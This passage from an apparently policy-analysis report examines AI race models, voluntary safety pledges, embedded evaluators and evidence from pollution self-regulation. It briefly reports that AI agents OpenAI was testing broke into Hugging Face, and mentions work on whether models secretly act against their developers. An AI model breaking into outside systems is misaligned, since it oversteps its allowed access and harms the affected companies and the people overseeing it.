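| Share each rival spends on speed after the promise | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Chance of disaster after the promise | 13% | 26% |
| Promising developer's payoff, before and after | 0.20, 0.22 | −0.14, −0.16 |

With two developers, the promise cuts the risk by a third and leaves the developer that makes it no worse off. The rival slows down too, because it can now win more often at a lower speed and would also suffer from a disaster. If the rival had kept its old speed, the risk would have been 17 per cent and the payoff to the developer that made the promise would have dropped to 0.13. The promise therefore has to convince the rival as well as the regulator. With five developers, the others hardly react, and the developer that holds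 back is worse off.

Each of the five developers expects to lose 0.14 by racing but would expect to lose 0.27 by dropping out, because the other four might still cause a disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues go further and find that above a critical number of firms, even reaching AGI first has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race.

The effects of other policies also depend on the number of firms. In the paper's model, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are fewer firms than the critical number, they also make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Restricting resources could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms. A cautious public project can help, since a government that puts safety first can act like the slow developer in the example.

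How rivals respond in practice is uncertain. A company has less reason to slow down if it thinks the danger is exaggerated or doubts that the promise will be kept. The paper's abstract claims only that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments.

### Agreements that developers may refuse

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts, Francisco Santos and Luís Moniz Pereira examine whether developers could escape a race by making agreements with each other. In their model, two developers compete for a large prize. A safe developer takes precautions that slightly reduce its payoff each round, and moves at a speed of 1. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and moves at a speed of, here, 1.5, but risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

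Because the prize is so large, the small costs and benefits along the way hardly matter. With the prize set at 1, a developer's average winnings per unit of time are roughly these:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 1.5 × (1 − risk) | 0.75 × (1 − risk) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when the risk is above 0.33, because 0.5 is then more than 0.75 × (1 − risk). But developers choose separately. In the model, they copy whichever strategy has been earning more, which favours the strategy that does better against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The unsafe strategy does better against such an opponent when the risk is below 0.78.

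This gives three zones. When the risk is above 0.78, developers choose safety without being told to. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they race, although both would be better off if neither did. Below 0.33, both are better off racing, and the paper treats the race as innovation that society should want.

One remedy is to punish every unsafe developer by slowing it down. If punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little, it stops most of the racing, including racing in the lowest-risk zone, which the paper regards as beneficial. To avoid stopping that beneficial racing, the regulator would need to know the risk in advance. If punishment burdens the punisher heavily, much of the racing in the middle zone continues.

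Han and colleagues instead propose an opt-in agreement in which the two developers can commit to being safe before the race. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and a developer that breaks it faces a sanction. A developer that refuses to sign faces no sanction, but one that was willing to sign will race against it.

At a risk of 0.6, two developers that keep an agreement get 0.5 each. If one refuses, both race and get 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 each. If the other developer stayed safe regardless, refusing would bring 0.6, which is more than keeping the agreement would. At a risk of 0.2, two developers that refuse get 0.6 each, so neither wants the agreement and nobody punishes them for refusing.

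In simulations with 100 developers, this arrangement reduced unsafe conduct across most of the middle zone compared with punishing everyone, without deterring the low-risk racing. Results were similar whether the other developer or an outside institution imposed the sanction. When the institution's sanction was half as strong, it deterred less of the harmful racing.

The agreement depends on the other side noticing a breach, and in the model punishment begins in the next round. If a developer that cheats might instead go undetected, it wins at full speed when it isn't caught and, we assume, gets nothing when it is. At a risk of 0.6, a detection rate of 17 per cent is then enough to make honesty the better choice. At a risk of 0.4, cheating is safer, so the detection rate must be at least 44 per cent.

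Sanctions must also hurt the cheat more than the punisher. A standard sanction in the model cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If imposing it slows the honest developer from 1 to 0.7, the honest developer still wins. If it slows the honest developer from 1 to 0, some cheats appear in the simulations. It is hard to see how one AI company could slow another at all. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation, and they expect contracts to make the agreements enforceable.

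For dangerous AI, the most doubtful assumption is that the only loss in a disaster is the risk-taker's winnings. Suppose a disaster also harms outsiders, and that this harm is worth nine times the prize. Society would then want both developers to be safe whenever the risk is above about 3 per cent, instead of 33. The developers' own incentives would not change, so between 3 and 33 per cent they would refuse the agreement and race, and nobody would sanction them. Letting developers refuse is therefore an advantage only if they bear most of the risk themselves.

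### Deciding when to release

Competition can also affect when a developer releases a finished model. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two developers whose products become better and safer with time. The first to release takes 70 per cent of the market. Each would like to wait, but fears that the other will release just before it does. Qi describes the paper as preliminary and incomplete, and it has not been peer-reviewed.

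The paper's baseline example gives these results, in arbitrary units:

| Policy | Release time | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | −0.59 |
| Mandatory delay of 0.19 | 0.38 | −1.14 |
| Tax equal to the expected harm | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Credible promises to wait | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Best minimum standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |

A minimum standard works because it prevents anyone from releasing a poor model first. Promises to wait until 2.40, when a developer without rivals would release, do almost as well in this example because little harm remains by then. If the harm were a hundred times as large, however, keeping that promise would give welfare of −0.59, while the best standard for that case would give 0.62.

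The promises in the table are also perfectly credible, because the model makes an early release impossible once a developer has promised to wait. Without that constraint, the outcome is the same as in the first row. If a broken promise leads to the no-policy outcome, promises are better than the tax only if *k* is above 0.54. Qi sees Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge in February 2026 as an example of a promise abandoned because of competition.

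Standards also have problems. Qi notes that European bodies have repeatedly been late in writing the technical standards for the EU's AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may only cause delay. A developer may also release its model first in a country without the standard.

Qi argues that a mandatory delay leads to the release of less finished models. A developer has to announce that its model is ready and then wait, and it can't improve the model in the meantime. Developers therefore announce earlier to keep their old release date, and the public gets a less finished model on the same day. Qi notes that this depends on development stopping at the announcement. If developers could keep working while they waited, Qi expects the delay to produce a later and better model.

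But the claim does not seem to follow even if development stops. In the paper's profit formula, a fixed delay reduces every payoff by the same proportion, whether a developer announces first or second, so neither developer has a reason to announce sooner. Both should still announce at 0.38 and release the same model at 0.57. Qi's exception has a similar problem. If development may continue, developers can announce early and still release at 0.38, unless the regulator refuses to accept an announcement until the model is ready. A regulator should still be wary of freezing a model during a review, because that could hold up safety fixes, but this paper is weak evidence against mandatory delays.

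### Sharing the cost of avoiding a law

When a threat hangs over a whole industry, some developers may free-ride, leaving it to the others to forestall the law. To show what this costs, Dawson and Segerson take two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100. The government wants total emissions of 16 and will tax both firms if they miss the target. If only one firm takes part, it has to make the whole cut. A firm's profits are:

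| | Other firm takes part | Other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm takes part | 96 | 84 |
| Firm does not | 100 | 64 |

Each firm does best to stay out if the other takes part, and to take part if the other stays out, since earning 84 is better than paying the tax. The firms therefore meet the target, but one of them makes all the cuts. This is wasteful because the last units are the most expensive to cut. Before tax, the firms earn 184 in total, compared with 192 if they had shared the cuts.

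A stricter target makes the arrangement more fragile. If the government wants total emissions of 12, a firm that acts alone earns 36, the same as it would under the tax, so both firms staying out becomes a possible outcome too. Dawson and Segerson also cite a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that found a lot of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements run through trade associations. The agency warned that this could put whole agreements at risk.

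In AI, a free-rider would probably take customers from the other firm, which doesn't happen in this example. Suppose a firm that stays out takes business worth 25 from a firm that takes part. Acting alone then brings 59, less than the 64 left after the tax, so neither firm will do it.

A *conditional commitment*, a promise to restrain oneself only if named others do the same, can help here. If each firm signs a pledge that takes effect only when both have signed, signing leads either to 96 or to the tax that would have come anyway. In the original example the condition isn't very believable, because a firm would rather act alone than pay the tax, and the other firm can exploit this by not signing. When firms compete, the free-rider also takes customers, which makes an unconditional promise less attractive and so makes a firm's refusal to act alone credible.

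It also makes breaking the agreement more attractive. A firm that signed and then secretly carried on as before would earn 125 instead of 96. A single holdout can also prevent the pledge from taking effect. If an agreement needs five companies and each is 80 per cent likely to sign, independently of the others, the chance that all five sign is about a third.

A binding rule avoids both problems if the government can enforce it. In the earlier example with five AI developers, a rule that halved everyone's speed would cut the risk of disaster from 29 to 14 per cent, and each developer would expect to gain 0.03 instead of losing 0.14. Yet if the other four slowed down voluntarily, the fifth could get 0.05 by going faster. All five might therefore ask for a law that makes them slow down, even though none would do so alone, just as a developer and a specialist may both want safety floors. Bueno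 de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago News, argues that calls for industry-wide rules may not be purely public-spirited, because common limits reduce the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

Leading developers began making such calls in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published in August, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The ideas under discussion included government vetting of new models, "pacing the frontier", and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body to test models across the industry.

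On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Developers would first let outside evaluators work inside their companies, then the industry would coordinate its pace, and finally governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take on its own. The same day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment.

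Embedded evaluators don't slow anyone down, so a developer gives up much less by matching this pledge than by matching a pause. They are useful because they might make a later agreement on pace enforceable. In the model of opt-in agreements, honesty is the better strategy only if the other side is likely enough to discover a breach, and a company can't easily see what happens inside a rival's data centre.

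Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design.

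OpenAI followed on 16 November with embedded assessments by four organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research would examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR would study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Goodfire would analyse the inner workings of models. Transluce agreed to spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

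OpenAI gave these assessors much less freedom than Anthropic had given METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve team members and choose which staff they speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that the company expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

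Some of the terms do protect the assessors. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still widen the access later.

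The difference between the companies would matter in an agreement on pace. If METR could detect a breach at Anthropic 80 per cent of the time and OpenAI's assessors could detect one 30 per cent of the time (both figures are invented), Anthropic would have reason to doubt that OpenAI was complying. In the earlier model, with a risk of 0.4, a 30 per cent chance of detection is too low to deter a developer from breaching the agreement.

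A separate METR study shows how hard it is for one developer to slow down and how much outsiders can learn about its pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The study began before Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, so it can't show how Anthropic responded. But as the race models would predict, Anthropic was speeding up during the study period even though its chief executive wanted the industry to slow down.

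Anthropic removed many details from the published version, including some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and could help others go faster. Any agreement on pace faces this difficulty, because rivals need enough information to trust each other, and some of that information could help them race. Evaluators could avoid part of the problem by seeing everything and publishing only whether a developer has kept to the agreement, if the rivals trust them.

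Anthropic's six-week delay came closer to the slowness that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have in mind. But nothing binds the company to the delay, so a rival has little reason to slow down in response. Six weeks may also be too short for a rival to change its plans.

### Would a common rule protect the leaders?

Critics suspect the leading developers want rules because rules would burden their smaller competitors more. The newsletter AI Central makes this argument about the White House accord, which suggests its measures may later become law. If they did, the signatories would already comply, while smaller companies and developers of freely downloadable models would have to build everything from scratch. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has also called the safety campaign a strategy to lock out competitors.

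In the race models, having fewer competitors may be safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and Qi both find that adding developers makes the race more dangerous. But neither result means protecting the current leaders is good policy overall. Less competition can mean higher prices and fewer new ideas, and it concentrates power in a few companies whose promises may be no more reliable than before.

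A rule can bind the leading developers without reaching small companies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would do this with a compute threshold. Such a threshold doesn't help a well-funded newcomer about to cross it, and a fixed number may cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, but most start-ups would have nothing to comply with.

Motives also matter less than what the rule requires. The critics' argument is strongest against a law that only copied the accord, since it would change little for the signatories and could be expensive for others. The argument is weaker against Anthropic's proposal that a public agency should be able to block risky models, since Anthropic's own models would be among the first to come before the agency. AI Central itself observes that in September the companies had publicly asked for more than the accord required. Their demands may have been insincere,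 or the administration may not have been willing to agree to more. The companies' lobbying on bills that would bind them is better evidence of which explanation is right. OpenAI's record is mixed, since it opposed safety bills in California before supporting them.

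## What does partial enforcement do?

A rule that legally applies to every developer may change the behavior of only some of them. The agency in charge may have too few inspectors, or a developer may follow the rule's wording without becoming safer. The level test therefore used the rule as the government enforces it, and the promise likewise has to be judged as developers keep it.

Even that comparison depends on how safety affects welfare. A promise of 0.5 that a developer always keeps and a rule that requires full safety but works only half the time both give average safety of 0.5. With the welfare function of the running example, 2*s* − *s*², the promise is worth 0.75 and the rule 0.5, because the first increases in safety add the most welfare. But if preventing a disaster requires safety of at least 0.8, the rule prevents it half the time and the promise never does.

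### If the developer sometimes breaks its promise

The running example assumed that both the promise and the law were certain to hold. The developer promised a safety level *r* of 0.5, a law requiring full safety passed with probability 0.25, and welfare was 0.78. The variants below are illustrations that use the same invented functions.

Suppose the developer keeps its promise with probability *k* = 0.5 and otherwise provides no safety at all. If the law fails, society can expect only half the benefit of the promised level. A law is therefore worth more to the regulator, which works until the chance of passing it is 1 − *k*(2*r* − *r*²). The developer's expected cost is

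```
p × 1  +  (1 − p) × k r²,     where p = 1 − k(2r − r²)
```

This is lowest when the developer promises about 0.64. The developer promises more than before partly because the regulator discounts its promises and partly because it expects to have to keep the promise only half the time. The chance of a law still rises from 0.25 to 0.56.

The law raises expected safety from 0.625 to 0.70, even though the promise has become less reliable. Welfare falls from 0.78 to 0.60 because the regulator now spends 0.16 on legislating instead of 0.03, and because safety varies more. There is now a 22 per cent chance of no safety at all, whereas before the developer always provided at least 0.5.

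The rise in safety also depends on the regulator knowing that *k* is only 0.5. If the regulator believes the promise is certain to be kept, the developer again promises 0.64, but the regulator raises the chance of a law only to 0.13. Expected safety drops to 0.41, and welfare is 0.50, the same as if the developer had promised nothing. If the developer kept its word less than half the time, the trusting regulator would do worse than with no promise.

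### If the law sometimes fails

Now suppose the developer always keeps its promise, but a law that passes changes its conduct only with probability *e* = 0.5. If the law doesn't work, the developer stays at *r*. The regulator gains half as much from passing the law, so it raises the chance of passage only to *e*(1 − *r*)². The chance that the law both passes and works is then *e*²(1 − *r*)². For any given promise, halving *e* cuts the threat to a quarter, because the law is half as likely to work and the regulator puts less effort into passing it.

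The developer responds by promising only 0.22. Expected safety falls to 0.34 and welfare to 0.44. The table compares this case with the others, including one where both the promise and the law are unreliable.

| | Promise | Chance a law passes | Expected safety | Welfare | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both certain | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Promise kept half the time | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
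| Law works half the time | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Both unreliable | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Weak public enforcement therefore also weakens voluntary restraint. If a government cuts its inspectors because developers are behaving well, the developers may behave less well afterwards.

In the last column, being unreliable leaves the developer 0.21 worse off when the regulator knows about it, so the developer has a reason to make its promises more credible. Weak enforcement leaves it 0.25 better off, so it also has a reason to oppose a larger budget for the agency. A developer could therefore sincerely support a safety law but lobby against funding its enforcement.

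A regulator with a weak law should still welcome the smaller promise. If *e* is 0.5 and there is no promise, average safety is 0.25 and welfare is 0.125. The promise adds about 0.31 to welfare, slightly more than the 0.28 it adds when the law is certain to work.

### Agreements that only a later law can punish

So far *k* has been a fixed number. In Glachant's model of non-binding agreements it depends on the terms and on the developer's incentives, because a firm keeps its word only if

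```
cost of the agreement  ≤  δ × (cost of the later law + cost of lobbying to weaken it)
```

Here δ is the weight the firm gives today to costs that will begin when the law takes effect. If legislators weight welfare by *w* and campaign contributions by 1 − *w*, then to get them to weaken the law, the firm must contribute *w*/(1 − *w*) times the welfare lost by weakening it.

In the running example, the law requires safety of exactly *w*. Complying with it costs the developer *w*² and lobbying costs *w*(1 − *w*), for a total of *w*. The developer therefore keeps an agreement on safety *s* as long as its cost, *s*², is at most δ*w*, so the strictest agreement it will keep is √(δ*w*). When δ is greater than *w*, this agreement is stricter than the law.

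| Weight legislators give to welfare | Safety under the law | Strictest agreement kept, δ = 0.9 | Strictest agreement kept, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Lobbying affects the comparison in two ways. It weakens the law that the agreement would replace, which makes the agreement look better. It also weakens the punishment for breaking the agreement, so the developer will keep only a less demanding one. Glachant finds that the advantage of an agreement is greatest when legislators' concern for welfare is neither very low nor very high, and that it grows with the firm's patience. His propositions imply that agreements are more likely to beat legislation where lobbying is strong. (The paper's concluding section states this the other way round, but the derivation supports the propositions.)

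An agreement can provide more safety than the law would and still provide too little. In the top row of the table, a patient developer provides three times as much safety as the law would require, but less than a third of the ideal level. Glachant expects strong lobbying and impatience to occur together, as in heavy industry and energy. Large AI developers in a close race may also combine the two. An agreement with them might then yield a safety level of 0.22, compared with 0.10 under the law, and neither would do much to prevent a catastrophe.

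Because a developer can sign merely to delay the law, the regulator also learns nothing from a signature. Refusing brings the law now, at a cost of *w*, while signing and then breaking the agreement brings it later, at a cost the developer discounts to δ*w*. Signing is therefore always better for the developer, however strict the terms.

The regulator would like to demand exactly as much as the developer will deliver, but it may not know how patient the developer is. Suppose δ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If *w* is 0.1, the regulator's best choice is to ask for safety of about 0.175, which the developer will provide with probability 0.69. Expected welfare is then 0.22, compared with 0.19 under the law, so the regulator accepts a substantial risk of a breach. If *w* is 0.4, the best agreement gives expected welfare of only about 0.40, compared with 0.64 under the law. These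 figures count a broken agreement as worth nothing, as Glachant does, although the later law would recover some of the loss.

### Penalties and inspections

A law can fail for similar reasons. Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* gave economists their standard account of when a penalty deters. In its simplest form, the account assumes that people care only about how much money they gain or lose on average. They will break a rule if the gain is larger than the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. The earlier test for keeping a promise adds the loss of future trust to the same calculation.

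Suppose skipping a safety test saves a developer $50 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance of punishment, the fine must be at least $500 million to deter the developer. If the chance is 50 per cent, $100 million is enough. Inspectors have to be paid and a fine costs society little, so inspecting rarely and fining heavily would be the cheapest policy if large fines could always be imposed and collected. But a company may be unable to pay, or a court may refuse to impose such a large fine for one missing test. The chance of punishment then falls as the fine rises, and the expected penalty may not increase.

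This gives one way to estimate *e*. If the regulator thinks the developer's gain from a violation is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100 million, an expected penalty of $50 million deters half of all violations, and *e* is 0.5. The gain is likely to rise in a close race, so *e* may fall even if the law and the agency stay the same.

Firms often comply more than such calculations predict. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, describe an explanation that Winston Harrington proposed in 1988. Fines for pollution were low and rare, but regulators focused on firms with bad records. Firms with good records therefore had a reason to comply despite the small fines, because they wanted to avoid that scrutiny.

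Threatening violators with closer inspection can stretch a small enforcement budget. Suppose safe conduct costs a developer 1 each quarter, the largest possible fine is 2, and the agency can inspect a fifth of developers each quarter. The expected fine is only 0.4, so developers violate the rule. The agency then announces that once it catches a violator, it will inspect them in each of the next six quarters, which will cost them 1 a quarter in disruption. Ignoring discounting, the expected loss from a violation rises to 0.2 × (2 + 6) = 1.6, so developers comply. Those already under inspection also comply, because a violation would bring a certain fine of 2. If few developers end up in this group, the agency needs few extra inspectors.

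The method suits frequent, minor violations by many firms. It offers less protection when a single violation could be disastrous, because the extra inspections would come too late. It also saves less when only five or six firms need watching. Both problems apply to frontier AI, although a watch list might still work for routine duties such as reporting incidents on time.

### When a pledge brings fewer inspections

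If regulators reward good records, a firm may be able to earn lenient treatment with a promise. Innes and Sam looked for this in 33/50, the Environmental Protection Agency's penalty-free programme on 17 toxic chemicals. Between 1991 and 1995 the agency invited 10,167 companies, and the 1,294 that joined had to file a plan for reducing their releases. The agency officially said that joining would neither increase nor reduce a company's exposure to enforcement.

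The data on 319 manufacturers and 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995 suggest otherwise. Companies that had recently faced an enforcement action were about 12 percentage points more likely to join. By 1995, participation had reduced inspections by 26 or 37 per cent, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44 per cent. The estimates control for each plant's past releases and violations, so cleaner plants attracting less attention does not seem to explain all of the difference. Participants may still have differed in ways that inspectors could see but the data do not record.

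The public apparently got lower releases in return. Innes and Sam estimate that participation reduced them by more than 45 per cent of the participants' 1990 average, after correcting for the possibility that companies already planning cuts were the ones that joined. Between 70 and 85 per cent of the effect came in the first full year. The early cuts lasted, but later years added little.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* They studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had joined the programme. Some of the plants had also made their own commitments. Releases fell over the period, but the plants' own commitments did not explain the decline.

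Their comparison is strict, because even the plants without commitments belonged to companies that had promised cuts. If head offices ordered reductions everywhere, the programme could have worked without producing any difference between the two groups. In 2009, Bi and Khanna also included plants of companies that never joined, and found that participation reduced releases. The programme therefore probably had some effect, but its size is uncertain. Part of the decline would have happened anyway, because an international treaty was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals.

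A government that gave AI developers similar leniency in exchange for a pledge would have to weigh the pledge against the weaker enforcement. If the leniency carried over to a future law and lowered *e* from 1 to 0.75, the developer's promise in the running example would fall from 0.50 to 0.38 and welfare from 0.78 to 0.66. It would be safer to make the leniency depend on measured results and to withdraw it when those results stop.

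### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with almost no enforcement. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and the public made little distinction between companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

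The codes required companies to reduce waste continuously but did not specify by how much. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress once a year, in a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

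King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. They used data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each plant's releases with those of similar-sized plants in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong. After the programme began, members did not improve faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but the difference was not statistically significant in a stricter model that compares each company with itself over time.

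King and Lenox attribute these results to two problems. Companies with poor records had the most to gain from the protection of a respectable label, and once they had it, they were under less pressure to improve. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, add evidence that the label benefited the industry as a whole. After a major industry crisis, an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more than before, and that harm fell after the industry set up its programme. So companies may have improved their reputations without polluting less.

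Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, doubted that King and Lenox had fully accounted for which companies join. If companies join because they find pollution hard to cut, the programme will look less effective than it is. They also noted that the stricter model relied on the few companies that changed their membership. They therefore predicted each company's membership from factors that should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied, such as regulatory pressure on the company's other plants. An early draft found no reduction in pollution per employee, and a few versions of the analysis found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in toxic air pollution. The final estimate was an increase of about 15 per cent in pollution per employee.

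From 2005 the association required members to obtain third-party certification, but this did not clearly solve the problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no such effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certification may make a breach more likely to be detected, but detection achieves little if the company faces no consequences. Certifiers may also have mainly checked management systems, which a plant can keep in good order without reducing its emissions.

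The record on accidents before certification is better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and finds that membership made accidents less likely. A plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms people outside. If so, developers should keep promises to protect their models from theft more reliably than promises to prevent harm to strangers.

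King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body. The institute had fewer members, who competed less with each other, and it was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its private assessment of a plant to the commission, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The comparison covers only two industries, which differ in many ways, but it is consistent with the running example, where voluntary restraint is stronger when public enforcement is strong.

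Studies that compare a programme's members with non-members can miss pollution cuts that both groups make because they fear a law that would apply to everyone. In King and Lenox's data, toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and the decline sped up after 1990 among non-members. Responsible Care may have contributed by drawing attention to companies that had not joined, but other pressures could have had the same effect.

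### The European carmakers' agreement

European policy on car emissions allows a rough comparison between a promise and a rule in the same industry. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter below the 1995 level. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009. The target applied to each association as a whole, so no single company had its own share to meet, and the only sanction was the prospect of a law.

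The industry missed the target, as the average new car sold in the European Union in 2008 emitted about 154 grams. The Commission had already announced in 2007 that it would propose a law, and the Union adopted one in 2009. The law required an average of 130 grams by 2015, phased in from 2012, and set each manufacturer's target according to the weight of its cars. A manufacturer that missed its target had to pay up to €95 per excess gram for every car it sold. The average was below 130 grams by 2013.

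Average emissions fell by about 15 per cent in the 12 years to 2007 and by about 20 per cent in the next six. The rule probably caused much of the later fall, though the recession, fuel prices and national taxes also pushed buyers towards smaller cars.

Glachant's condition helps explain why the threat of a law did so little before 2007. The penalties began 14 years after the promise. A company that gave each year 95 per cent of the weight of the year before would, in 1998, have valued a euro of those costs at about 49 cents. Each company also knew that its own failure would have little effect on whether the industry met the target.

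The official figures overstate the rule's effect because they came from a laboratory test. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, cars emitted about 9 per cent more on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 42 per cent more in 2015. Official emissions fell by about 30 per cent between those years, but corrected for this gap they fell by only about 8 per cent. The European Union began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017, eight years after it adopted the rule. Manufacturers facing a fine for a bad result had learned to do well on the laboratory test. An AI rule that required a model to pass a fixed set of safety tests would give developers the same incentive.

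## Have AI developers kept their commitments?

AI developers have mostly promised to follow procedures, such as testing a model before releasing it, and outsiders rarely see whether they do. This makes their promises harder to check than those of chemical companies and carmakers, which promised measurable cuts that researchers could compare with actual emissions. The record is also short, since it begins in 2023.

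A developer *breaches* a promise if it does not do what the promise requires while it is in force. It *revises* a promise if it first changes the wording, using the procedure it set for itself. Some promises are so vague that almost no conduct would clearly break them. A regulator estimating *k* should count some revisions as failures, because withdrawing a promise just as it becomes burdensome to keep removes the same public protection as a breach would.

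### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, report publicly on what their models could do, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody had the job of checking compliance.

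In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

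The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6. Signing early probably did not cause the difference. Six of the seven early signatories were large developers that by 2024 belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the later group's average.

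A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero, but a company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 per cent, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two thirds.)

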